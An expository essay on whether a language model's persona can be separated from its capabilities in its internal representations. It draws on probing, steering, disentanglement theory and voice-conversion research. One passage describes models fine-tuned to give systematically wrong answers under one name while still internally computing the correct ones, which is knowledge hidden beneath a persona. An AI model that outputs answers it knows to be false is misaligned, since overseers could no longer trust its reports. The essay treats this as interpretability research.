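# Can a Model's Persona Be Separated from Its Capabilities in Its Representations?

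## What would it mean to separate persona from capability, and why compare it with speech?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and one network can write as many different characters, such as a surly clerk or the polite assistant that most users meet. Researchers have found patterns in the network's internal numbers that track these characters, and they can strengthen or weaken the patterns while the model runs. It is much less clear whether they can do so without changing how well the model adds, reasons or writes code. Part of the difficulty is that "without changing" can mean several things, some far easier to achieve than others.

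Suppose a user tells a model to play a careless schoolboy and asks for 27 + 35. The model replies 52, the answer of someone who forgot to carry the one. We can't tell from the reply alone whether the instruction disrupted the model's arithmetic or the network arrived at 62 and then produced the mistake such a boy would make.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. A reader who has only the story cannot tell whether the author knows better and wants the character to be wrong, believes the claim too, or chose the digits for some purpose outside the story, such as a coded message.

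### Persona, capability and performance

Marks and colleagues use "persona" for any character that a model learns to simulate from its training text, whether a real person, a fictional one or an AI system. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. A persona includes the character's traits, manner and self-description. Carelessness is one such trait. It is the low end of conscientiousness in the Big Five, a standard scheme of personality dimensions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists carelessness among ten traits that researchers have located inside a model.

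Capability is harder to define. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no view on whether models are agents. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which stays fixed across situations, and performance, which varies. Their example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He does worse in a dark room, but he has not lost the skill. For a language model, the prompt is a large part of the conditions that affect performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, had raised the same problem about machines that fail in ways people do not.

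Good performance can also be misleading about a model's capabilities. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

Capability here means what a model can do when something draws out its knowledge and skill in full, and performance means how well it does in one role. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a capability as measurable behaviour whose average score stays well above a baseline across a range of questions and prompts. By that definition, whether the model given the schoolboy prompt can add depends on whether the range includes that prompt. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. This distinction fits the schoolboy case better. If the model is only playing the part,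 its ability to add is latent while it answers as the schoolboy.

Work on simulated pupils gives some evidence about which account fits. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pupil who got this problem wrong. A student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15, so what is the average speed? The correct answer is 12, and Qwen3.5-397B gave that answer in three role-play set-ups meant to simulate the pupil. The researchers then had the same model predict, in the third person, what the pupil would do. It predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds, and the simulated answer came out as 12.5. The researchers argue that a model must know the right method to judge where a learner will depart from it. If so, producing the wrong answer depended on the model still being able to solve the problem.

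Competence leakage is a role-play failure in which the model shows skill that its character should lack. On a Brazilian school examination, the weakest third of real students scored 22%, while role-played versions of them scored 78–83%. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying tension the competence paradox. Role-play can also understate students' skill. On a set of Chinese primary-school problems, real pupils averaged 0.83 and role-played ones about 0.50. Role-play seems to impose a skill level set by the model and the prompt, more than it reveals the model's full skill.

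Context can also change a model's performance substantially while the network stays the same. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) re-ran cases in which a simulated child had already shown more knowledge than its assigned profile allowed. On subtraction, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 90.0% of the time when its instructions included the earlier conversation. The researchers chose these cases because they had already failed, so the figures are not base rates.

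### Directions and probes

Researchers can't explain the schoolboy's 52 from behaviour alone, so they look inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing steps called layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called an activation. An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

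Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the average activation was (5, 1) for careless replies and (1, 4) for careful ones. Subtracting the careful average from the careless one gives (4, −3), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.8, −0.6). The result is a direction, a fixed vector along which carelessness varies. Lambert describes computing real persona directions the same way, by subtracting one average from another.

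An activation's projection on a direction of length 1 is how far the activation lies along that direction, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For the activation (3, 2) and the carelessness direction (0.8, −0.6), the projection is 3 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.6) = 1.2. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, usually by adding a direction to them. Adding five times the carelessness direction moves the activation to (7, −1) and raises its projection from 1.2 to 6.2.

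Now suppose a second direction tracks correct arithmetic. The effect of steering on the activation's projection along this direction depends on the angle between the two directions, which cosine similarity measures. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite directions. Here are two possible arithmetic directions, with the activation's projection on each before and after the push towards carelessness.

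| Arithmetic direction | Cosine with carelessness | Projection before | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| (0, 1) | −0.6 | 2 | −1 |

Making the character more careless leaves the arithmetic reading unchanged if the two directions are orthogonal, but lowers it if their cosine is −0.6. Real directions are rarely this neat. Lambert reports a cosine of −0.843 between "outgoing" and "solitary", so even antonyms are not exact opposites. Orthogonality in one layer also doesn't guarantee that the two properties stay separate, because later layers take in the whole activation and can mix them again.

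A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations to predict a property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a projection with a threshold. Different probes can give different results on the same activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tried to read the first digit of a model's answer to sums such as 652 + 185. A linear probe did badly at every layer, while a circular probe, which treats digits as points around a circle, did well. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

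Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, applied linear probes to a case much like the careless schoolboy. They fine-tuned models to judge statements correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and tested them on Bob's.

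On Alice's prompts the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned either from them. On Bob's prompts the two differ, so testing the probe there shows which one it learned. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the right answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one.) The model was still computing the correct answer on Bob's prompts while giving a different one. The experiment shows that knowledge can survive under a persona that hides it, but not that it always will. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and training a model to follow Bob's rule differs from prompting it to act a part.

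### Four meanings of "separate"

Persona and capability are factors, meaning sources of variation that a representation mixes together. Claims to have separated two factors vary in strength, with at least four levels.

The weakest sense of separation is that probes can read each factor. Mallen and colleagues showed roughly this, but the factors could still be heavily entangled. If every careless character in the data also got sums wrong, one direction would work for both probes.

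A stronger claim is that researchers can remove one factor and still read the other. Removal, or erasure, means editing the representation until a probe can no longer find the property. This would fail in the example just given, because deleting carelessness would also delete the arithmetic signal. Claims of removal also depend on the probe used, since a nonlinear probe may still find a property that a linear one misses.

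A swap is stronger than deletion. Researchers replace one value of a factor with another, turning the careless schoolboy into a meticulous accountant while the arithmetic information stays readable. Deletion only has to destroy the persona, but a swap also has to replace it with something the later layers can use.

The strongest claim is that changing either persona or capability leaves the behaviour governed by the other unchanged. The model would then have the same skills available whether it played the accountant or the schoolboy. Reading the two separately from the model's activations is not enough to show this, because a network can represent the right answer and still fail to act on it.

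This last meaning is the one most people care about, and it is hard to test. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found that persona prompts lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 17 to 30 points in all eight models tested. But a model playing a careless character should get some sums wrong, so a drop in its accuracy could come from lost skill or good acting. If its accuracy stays perfect, the persona has probably not taken hold. A fair test has to elicit the skill while the model is still in persona, for instance by asking what a careful person would answer. Another option is to change a trait unrelated to arithmetic, such as cheerfulness, and check that accuracy stays the same.

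### Content, speaker and prosody

Speech researchers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. A recording of someone talking mixes content (what the person says), speaker (whose voice it is) and prosody (pitch, rhythm and stress). Voice conversion changes the voice and keeps the content. *Reimagining Speech* (Bargum, Serafin and Erkut, 2023) reviews 123 studies of voice conversion and describes the usual method. A system extracts content and speaker information separately, replaces the numbers that represent the speaker with another person's, and rebuilds the sound. If the system uses the original speaker's numbers instead, it should reproduce the original recording.

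This makes speech a good place to see what separation takes. The recordings come with reliable speaker labels, and the swap succeeds if it produces the same words in the new voice. When both people have recorded the same sentence, researchers can compare the result with the second speaker's own recording. Researchers have also spent years measuring leakage, which is information about one factor that remains in, or moves with, the part of the representation meant for another. They can use a speech recogniser to check whether the words were preserved and a speaker-verification system to check for traces of the old voice.

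The comparison with speech may fail in several ways. Anyone can read any sentence aloud, so speaker and content vary almost independently. Persona and capability are harder to separate because some skill, or lack of it, may be part of the persona. For example, a character who cannot add is not a convincing mathematics professor. Speech researchers also have a list of speakers, but there is no equivalent list of personas. A researcher who prompts a model to be careless knows what the instruction was, but must still judge whether the reply fits it.

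A recording contains the sentence that was spoken, but no single activation contains the ability to add, because a capability is a disposition that shows only over many questions under the right conditions. Engineers also build voice conversion systems to separate the speaker's voice from the content, while persona research mostly looks for a separation in networks that nobody trained to have one.

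Even the speech categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Bargum and colleagues classify a person's idiolect, their habitual words and phrases, as a linguistic factor. Voice conversion can therefore succeed even if a friend could still recognise the original speaker by their phrasing. In a language model, such habits of wording are a large part of the persona.

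## Can data alone show which factor is which?

Voice conversion relies on recordings labelled by speaker. Without those labels, a network might still learn to separate voices from words, since the two vary separately in the data. Whether it can is a question of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. If two sets of parameters produce the same distribution, more data will never show which set is right.

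### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose each recording depends on two independent numbers, s for the speaker and c for the content. Both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2

Each new number mixes speaker and content equally. Both still have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so u and v have the same joint distribution as s and c. On a plot, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

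The recordings don't reveal the rotation either, because a network that stores u and v can recover s as (u + v)/√2 and c as (u − v)/√2, and then generate the same sound.

*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) describes two codes for the position of a shape on a screen. One stores the horizontal and vertical positions, and the other stores their sum and difference. Both codes hold the same information, so a probe with access to the whole code could recover the position from either. But moving the shape sideways in the second code requires changing both numbers. If a language model stored persona and skill as a sum and a difference, a probe could read both, but changing either stored number would alter both persona and skill.

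The problem partly disappears when the factors are not Gaussian. If s and c are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. Now u and v are no longer independent, because v must be 0 when u is at its maximum, and this dependence distinguishes them from the true axes. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, a sum of independent quantities is generally closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so an algorithm can find the factors by searching for the least Gaussian directions. This method, independent component analysis (ICA), recovers the factors up to their order and scale. It works when each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors, but neural networks and most natural processes combine factors in more complicated ways.

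### The impossibility theorem

Researchers call a representation disentangled when each factor has its own number or group of numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabeled data cannot guarantee such a representation. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the factors' distribution unchanged but make every new number depend on every original factor almost everywhere. The data alone therefore cannot show whether a learner has found the factors or one of these mixtures.

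The square in the last example rules out a plain rotation, but not a nonlinear one. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate by 45 degrees and then undo the stretching. For factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 0.99) after the stretching, (−0.70, 0.70) after the rotation and (0.24, 0.76) once the stretching is undone. Both final numbers depend on both original ones, and the points still fill the square evenly.

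The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also places no limits on how the factors produce the data. Real data may have structure that suits a particular kind of network, so unsupervised learning could still succeed in practice, but its success would depend on built-in assumptions that happen to match the data.

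To see how often this happens, the researchers trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images with known factors, such as shape and position. They compared six methods, each with six settings and 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. All six methods train variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it.

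The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The researchers also could not reliably pick good runs without labels. When they chose a setting by its score on one dataset and measure, it matched or beat a random choice on others in only 54.9% of trials. The theorem holds for models of any size, but these percentages come from small networks and toy images and may not carry over to a language model.

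### What labels and pairs add

Extra information can rule out the false solutions. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended ICA to nonlinear mixtures by adding an observed variable, such as the time of each measurement. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) notes that this variable can also be a class label. For this to work, the factors must be independent once the label is known, and their distributions must change enough from label to label. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) connected this theory to the kind of network Locatello and colleagues had tested.

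The rotation example shows why a label helps. If s has variance 4 and c has variance 1 under one label, the covariance of u and v is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The rotated numbers are then no longer independent, so the learner can reject them. Smith builds on this idea by disturbing each factor by a recorded amount. A learner can identify each factor if the factors' variances respond differently to these amounts, but factors with the same response stay mixed. The proof assumes Gaussian disturbances, and the image experiments targeted factors the experimenter already knew.

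Pairs of examples that share some factors can also help identify the factors. Suppose two recordings share a speaker, with (s, c) equal to (1, 0.2) in one and (1, −1) in the other. The speaker number stays at 1, but both rotated numbers change, from (0.85, 0.57) to (0, 1.41). Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs are enough to recover every factor, even if the learner is given only the number of factors that changed. The proof requires that the factors are independent, that different factor values produce different data, and that the set of shared factors varies from pair to pair. With two factors, the last condition means that some pairs share the speaker and others share the content. The researchers also trained over 15,000 networks on five image datasets and found that pairs gave reliable disentanglement,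 even when the method had to estimate the number of changed factors.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses three kinds of partial information: pairs of examples, labels for only some factors, and rankings of which example has more of a factor. Each has its own guarantees and limits.

Researchers can also make pairs by altering an example, such as by cropping or recolouring a photograph of a dog, which still shows a dog afterwards. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied networks that learn similar codes for two versions of the same example while spreading the codes of different examples apart. They proved that the resulting code holds all the information about whatever the alterations leave fixed, and nothing else.

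This theorem allows the factors to be dependent, and the fixed part may even influence the changing part. But the fixed part must be identical in both versions, and every other variable must have some chance of changing. All combinations of factors must be possible, and different combinations must produce different data. The proof also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

In simulations, the learned code predicted the fixed part almost perfectly. It explained only 7% of the variance in the changing part when all the variables were independent, but 80% when the fixed part influenced the changing part. Much of that rise is expected, because a code that captures the fixed part can also predict whatever the fixed part influences. Similarly, if professors in the data are better at mathematics than schoolboys, a probe may predict the persona from a code that contains only mathematical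 skill. But some information about the changing part probably did leak into the code, which still explained 37% of the variance when variables were correlated only within each part. In that case, a code containing only the fixed part could not have predicted the changing part.

The theorem does not guarantee a clean code for the part that changes. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover both parts without matched pairs, from collections such as photographs of men and of women. The two parts may be correlated, but the collections must differ enough. Small changes in the fixed part must also move the data in directions at right angles to those caused by small changes in the other part. If the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the fixed part is still recoverable, but traces of it can remain in the code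 for the changing part.

### When two factors rarely come apart

Correlated factors are harder to separate because few examples show the difference between them. Here are 1,000 imaginary replies from simulated pupils.

| Manner | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 490 | 10 |
| Careless | 10 | 490 |

A classifier that calls every wrong answer careless is right 98% of the time. Only 20 replies have carelessness without error, or error without carelessness, and a labeler who mislabels 2% of the replies would make about as many mistakes. With 250 replies in each cell, there would be 500 such replies. If there were none, the data could not distinguish the factors at all.

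The imbalance also distorts directions. If carelessness and errors are each scored 0 or 1 and plotted on separate axes, the average careless reply is at (1, 0.98) and the average careful one is at (0, 0.02). The difference between them is (1, 0.96), which points about 44 degrees away from the carelessness axis, almost the same mixture as in the rotation example. If all four combinations of carelessness and error were equally common, the difference would be (1, 0), which lies along the carelessness axis.

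*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports that when the prompts contrasted young women with old men, the direction meant for age also changed gender. The remedy was to balance the prompts. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that, for text, comparing two answers to the same input reduces differences in subject matter. But a careless and a careful answer to the same arithmetic problem may still differ in both manner and correctness.

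When factors are correlated, a network can even fit the data better by mixing them. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with foot length and height in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. A network that treats the two as separate, independent numbers will generate many tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data. The researchers proved that when the true factors are correlated, a model that assumes they are independent can fit the data perfectly only by mixing them.

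"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" trained 4,260 networks to measure how correlations between factors affect whether networks separate them. In one set of images, the entanglement score for an object's size and viewing angle was 0.08 when the two were independent and 0.38 when they were strongly correlated. Networks trained on the correlated images often used one number for the two factors rising together and another for the difference between them. Adjusting the trained networks with 100 labeled images lowered the score to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better, often giving perfect disentanglement scores.

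Full labels don't remove the problem if the data are noisy. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, worked out a case with two factors whose correlation was 0.8, each measured with some noise. The best predictor of each factor used 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other's, because the correlation helped make up for the noise. This predictor explained 91.9% of the variance, but only 87.6% once the correlation disappeared.

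Forcing the two codes to be independent worsened the results, with 69.8% explained before the change and 65.0% after. Requiring independence only among cases with the same true value of a factor gave 90.9% both before and after. A persona code should therefore be allowed to predict skill as well as the true persona does, but should carry no further information about skill.

Steering offers another check, but *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that behaviour may not single out one direction. If a direction n has no effect on later layers, then adding a steering vector v has the same effect as adding v + n, at least for small changes. But v and v + n can have different cosines with an arithmetic direction, so a measured angle may partly reflect n, which the model doesn't use.

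Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two small models. Adding a random orthogonal vector to the steering vector barely changed the measured trait. Steering vectors computed in two different ways had similar effects, even though the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. These tests are weaker evidence than the argument itself. The random vectors had length 1, which is a small change if the steering vector is long, and two opposed vectors can have similar effects because neither steers the model much. The main tests also measured only the trait, so vectors that matched on politeness could still differ in their effect on arithmetic.

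### Does changing the role change only the persona?

Speech collections usually contain many sentences from each speaker. Two sentences from one person have different words but the same voice, barring changes such as a cold or a new microphone. A theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues implies that such pairs can isolate the speaker. Isolating the words would require different people reading the same sentence, or another constraint, such as the carefully sized bottleneck in the voice conversion system AutoVC.

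Language-model researchers often do the reverse, having a model answer the same question in many roles. The persona is then the part that changes, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that part. They can also have the model answer many questions in one role. Because a model will answer any question in any role, they can easily collect answers for every combination of role and question, while few speech collections are this complete.

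But such a grid separates persona from the question rather than from capability. Capability, unlike performance, is the same in every cell because the network is the same, so the data contain no pattern that a learner could use to identify it. Researchers have to use something that does vary, such as whether the answer is correct or, as in Mallen and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob, whether a statement is true.

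If performance stands in for capability, roles would have to leave performance unchanged, and often they don't. Ji and colleagues gave models the same tasks with and without a professional role, such as cardiologist, and had a language model grade the answers against checklists. With a role, scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores for factual accuracy rose by 9.1 points in the largest Qwen model and fell by 4.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that personality changes can shift reasoning scores too. The underlying capability may be intact, but the paired answers show only performance.

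Image researchers also struggle to make alterations that change only what they intend. When von Kügelgen and colleagues rotated whole images, the object's position changed along with its angle. When they used recolouring alone, a classifier could identify the object from the resulting code only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when they combined recolouring with small crops. They warn that the choice of alteration determines which properties count as fixed.

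The choice of roles has the same effect. If researchers compare a careless schoolboy with a meticulous accountant, arithmetic accuracy changes with the role, so the method will assign it to the persona. If they compare a cheerful accountant with a gloomy one and accuracy stays the same, the method will assign it to the factor that stays fixed across roles. Both experiments could produce a clean split, but with the boundary in different places.

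## How do voice conversion systems split speech, and when does it work?

Recordings of one person saying many sentences can be enough to isolate the voice, but not the words. Early voice conversion systems learned from parallel recordings, in which two people read the same sentences, but these are expensive to collect. In the late 2010s, several groups tried to do without them by treating content as the information left in a recording once the speaker is known. AutoVC did this with a very simple design, so it shows most clearly why such a split can work.

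### AutoVC

*AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used an autoencoder, which compresses speech into a code and rebuilds it. The input is a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. AutoVC's spectrograms have 80 frequency bands and 62.5 time steps (frames) per second, or 5,000 numbers for each second of speech. The system has three main parts.

1. The speaker encoder turns a recording into a list of 256 numbers called a speaker embedding. The researchers trained it beforehand on 3,549 speakers, so that recordings of one person get similar embeddings and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones.
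2. The content encoder receives the spectrogram with the speaker embedding attached to every frame. It outputs only 64 numbers for each block of 32 frames, or 125 numbers per second. This narrow output is the bottleneck.
3. The decoder receives the content code and a speaker embedding, repeats them to fill the missing frames, and produces a new spectrogram. A separate network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

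AutoVC never practises conversion during training. The content encoder and decoder only learn to rebuild each recording, using an embedding of the same speaker, by minimising a loss with two main terms:

L = L_recon + λ · L_content

L_recon is the squared difference between the original spectrogram and the rebuilt one. L_content is the difference between their content codes, so training pushes the two codes to match. The researchers set the weight λ to 1. To convert a voice, they keep the content code and give the decoder another person's embedding.

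The width of the bottleneck determines whether this works. For example, if a stretch of speech contains 100 bits of content and 20 bits about the speaker, a 120-bit code has room for both, so the content encoder can copy the original voice along with the words. With a 100-bit code, the encoder has to leave out 20 bits. The decoder already gets the speaker from the embedding, so losing speaker information doesn't hurt the reconstruction, but losing content does. Training therefore favours a code that contains only content. A 60-bit code is too small to hold all the content.

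When the content code is the right width, it holds no trace of the original speaker, and nothing in the decoder's input distinguishes a conversion from an ordinary reconstruction. Conversions should then sound as good as reconstructions. This inference requires speaker and content to be independent, because otherwise some pairings of content code and speaker embedding would be unlike anything in training. The researchers assume this independence by modeling every speaker's content as drawn from the same distribution.

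Their theorem makes the argument precise for long recordings. Besides supposing that all speakers produce the same amount of information, it makes four assumptions:

1. All recordings of one speaker have the same embedding.
2. Different speakers have different embeddings.
3. Speech is a random process whose statistics stay the same over time. Each frame depends on only a fixed number of earlier frames, and the speech can take only finitely many values.
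4. For a recording of T frames, the content code has n* + T^(2/3) dimensions, rounded down, where n* is the length of the best possible code for the speech when the speaker is already known.

Under these assumptions, there is an encoder and a decoder for which the loss tends to zero as the number of frames, T, grows. The converted speech also comes to match the target speaker saying the source's content, in the sense that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, tends to zero when divided by T. The spare room in the code, T^(2/3), grows more slowly than the recording. It is 100 for 1,000 frames and 10,000 for a million, so the spare room per frame falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

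The theorem shows that a suitable encoder and decoder exist, but not that training will find them, and in practice nobody knows n*. Its guarantee against leakage is also weak, because the proof shows only that the speaker information per frame in the content code tends to zero. Identifying one of 40 speakers takes about 5.3 bits in total, however long the recording is, so a code could identify the speaker perfectly and still meet this condition.

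Qian and colleagues therefore also measured leakage directly. They built a narrower and a wider version of AutoVC and trained a classifier to identify which of 40 speakers each content code came from. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Version | Numbers per second in the content code | Reconstruction error | Speaker-classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
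| AutoVC | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Too wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

AutoVC comes close to the wide version on reconstruction and to the narrow one on leakage, as the argument implies. But 12% is still almost five times the rate for guessing, so some speaker information remained. Both measurements come from the training data. Classifiers usually do better there than on new recordings, though a stronger classifier might have found more speaker information. The wide version also left out the content term of the loss, so width was not the only difference. Three widths are also too few to show how precisely the bottleneck has to be sized.

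### Other ways to remove the speaker

An older approach used adversarial training to remove speaker information directly. *Multi-target Voice Conversion without Parallel Data by Adversarially Learning Disentangled Audio Representations* (2018) added a classifier that predicted the speaker from the content code, and trained the encoder to make the classifier fail.

Many systems run such a contest with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the classifier. Training computes a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the error. The layer passes the code forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder. If raising an encoder weight would help the classifier, training lowers that weight. The classifier gets better at identifying the speaker while the encoder removes the information the classifier uses.

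Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Content and Fine-Grained Prosody Information*, used gradient reversal to keep information about the words out of the prosody code. When they removed gradient reversal, listeners' ratings on a five-point scale fell from 3.65 to 3.20 for naturalness and from 3.75 to 3.36 for similarity to the target speaker.

Adversarial training removes only the speaker information that the opposing classifier can find. After the 2018 system was trained against a speaker classifier, a test classifier could still identify the correct speaker out of 20 from 45.1% of content codes. Qian and colleagues ran a similar test on AutoVC with the same 20 speakers and got 14.2%, compared with 5% for guessing. They concluded that a tuned bottleneck works better than the more elaborate adversarial method. The two figures come from separate experiments, but the gap is large.

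AutoVC's loss, however, contains no explicit penalty for speaker information in the content code. Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2021) added one in *Improving Zero-Shot Voice Style Transfer via Disentangled Representation Learning*. Their penalty is based on mutual information, which measures how much one code reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. Nobody can calculate it exactly for such codes, so they trained a second network to predict the speaker code from the content code. The penalty is high when the network predicts a recording's speaker code much better from that recording's content code than from the content codes of other recordings. A separate speaker encoder matched 92.2% of conversions to the right target with the penalty and 89.4% without it. The gain is modest, and the penalty, like the adversarial method, depends on how good the second network is.

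Another way to restrict the content code is quantisation, which allows only a fixed list of values. In *A Comparison of Discrete and Soft Speech Units for Improved Voice Conversion*, van Niekerk, Carbonneau and colleagues (2021) used HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden stretches of it. They sorted HuBERT's activations into 100 clusters and replaced each frame with the number of its nearest cluster. With 100 clusters, each frame carries at most 6.6 bits, which leaves little room for the fine detail of a voice.

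It also represents sounds that fall between clusters poorly. If a frame from the word "fin" lies slightly closer to the cluster for "th" than to the one for "f", the code records "th" and the system produces "thin". The researchers addressed this by training a network to output probabilities for all the clusters, which they call soft units. A soft unit can record that the frame was, say, 52% "th" and 48% "f", and the decoder can use the neighbouring sounds to resolve the ambiguity.

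They tested both codes by converting many speakers to a single target voice. The word error rate (WER), the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, measured how well the content survived, and lower is better. They tested the voice with a speaker-verification system, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Its equal error rate (EER) is its error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Here an EER of 50% means that the system could not distinguish converted speech from real recordings of the target speaker.

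| Content code from HuBERT | WER | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2.8% | 27.8% |
| Discrete units | 5.4% | 49.8% |
| Soft units | 2.6% | 45.6% |

Discrete units hid the source speaker almost completely but doubled the word errors. Soft units had as few errors as the original activations and hid the speaker only slightly less well. The trade-off was steeper for French speech, because all the units were learned from English. Switching from discrete to soft units cut the word error rate from 64.6% to 28.2%, but it also lowered the equal error rate, which is higher when the speaker is better hidden, from 49.6% to 33.9%. Van Niekerk and colleagues suspect that the soft units kept more of the source speaker's accent.

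In *CONTENTVEC*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the speaker's identity by altering the recordings. The method relies on formants, the frequencies that the vocal tract strengthens. Their overall height depends largely on the speaker, while the ratios between them help determine which vowel a listener hears. For example, multiplying formants at 500 and 1,500 Hz by 1.2 gives 600 and 1,800 Hz, which changes the voice but keeps the ratio at 3.

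ContentVec is a version of HuBERT with three changes, the first of which uses these altered recordings. The researchers made two versions of each recording by multiplying its formants by one random factor and its pitch by another, then changing the balance of frequencies. Training rewards the network for giving matching activations to the same moment in both versions and different activations to different moments. Von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed this strategy for images, and here too the alterations define what counts as content. Every frame's pitch changes by the same factor, so both versions keep the sentence's rise and fall in pitch, and the comparison doesn't train the network to discard it.

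The second change is to the labels the network learns to predict. An existing voice conversion system first converts all the training recordings to one voice, and HuBERT then produces cluster labels from the converted recordings. The third change supplies a speaker embedding to the layers that make the prediction, so that the main network doesn't have to encode any speaker information left in the labels. AutoVC uses the same idea.

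Speaker identification from ContentVec's activations was up to 36% less accurate than from a comparable HuBERT without the changes. The changes also reduced content errors, from 6.0% to 5.1% in telling similar speech sounds apart and from 6.5% to 5.7% of words in a recogniser built on the network. But the network became worse at finding a spoken phrase in other recordings, and the researchers acknowledge a slight loss of content. Accent also became harder to identify, although none of the three changes targeted it.

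### Why prosody is the hardest factor

Prosody depends partly on the sentence and partly on the speaker. A rising pitch can turn a statement into a question, but people also differ in how high and how fast they speak, and in how much their pitch varies. AutoVC can represent prosody only in the content code or the speaker embedding, and the AutoVC paper counts it as content.

Qian, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *F0-consistent many-to-many non-parallel voice conversion via conditional autoencoder*, found that AutoVC put some of the pitch information in each part of the split. (F0 is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch.) When AutoVC converted between men's and women's voices, the pitch jumped back and forth between the source speaker's range and the target's. A plot of the converted pitches had two peaks, one for each gender.

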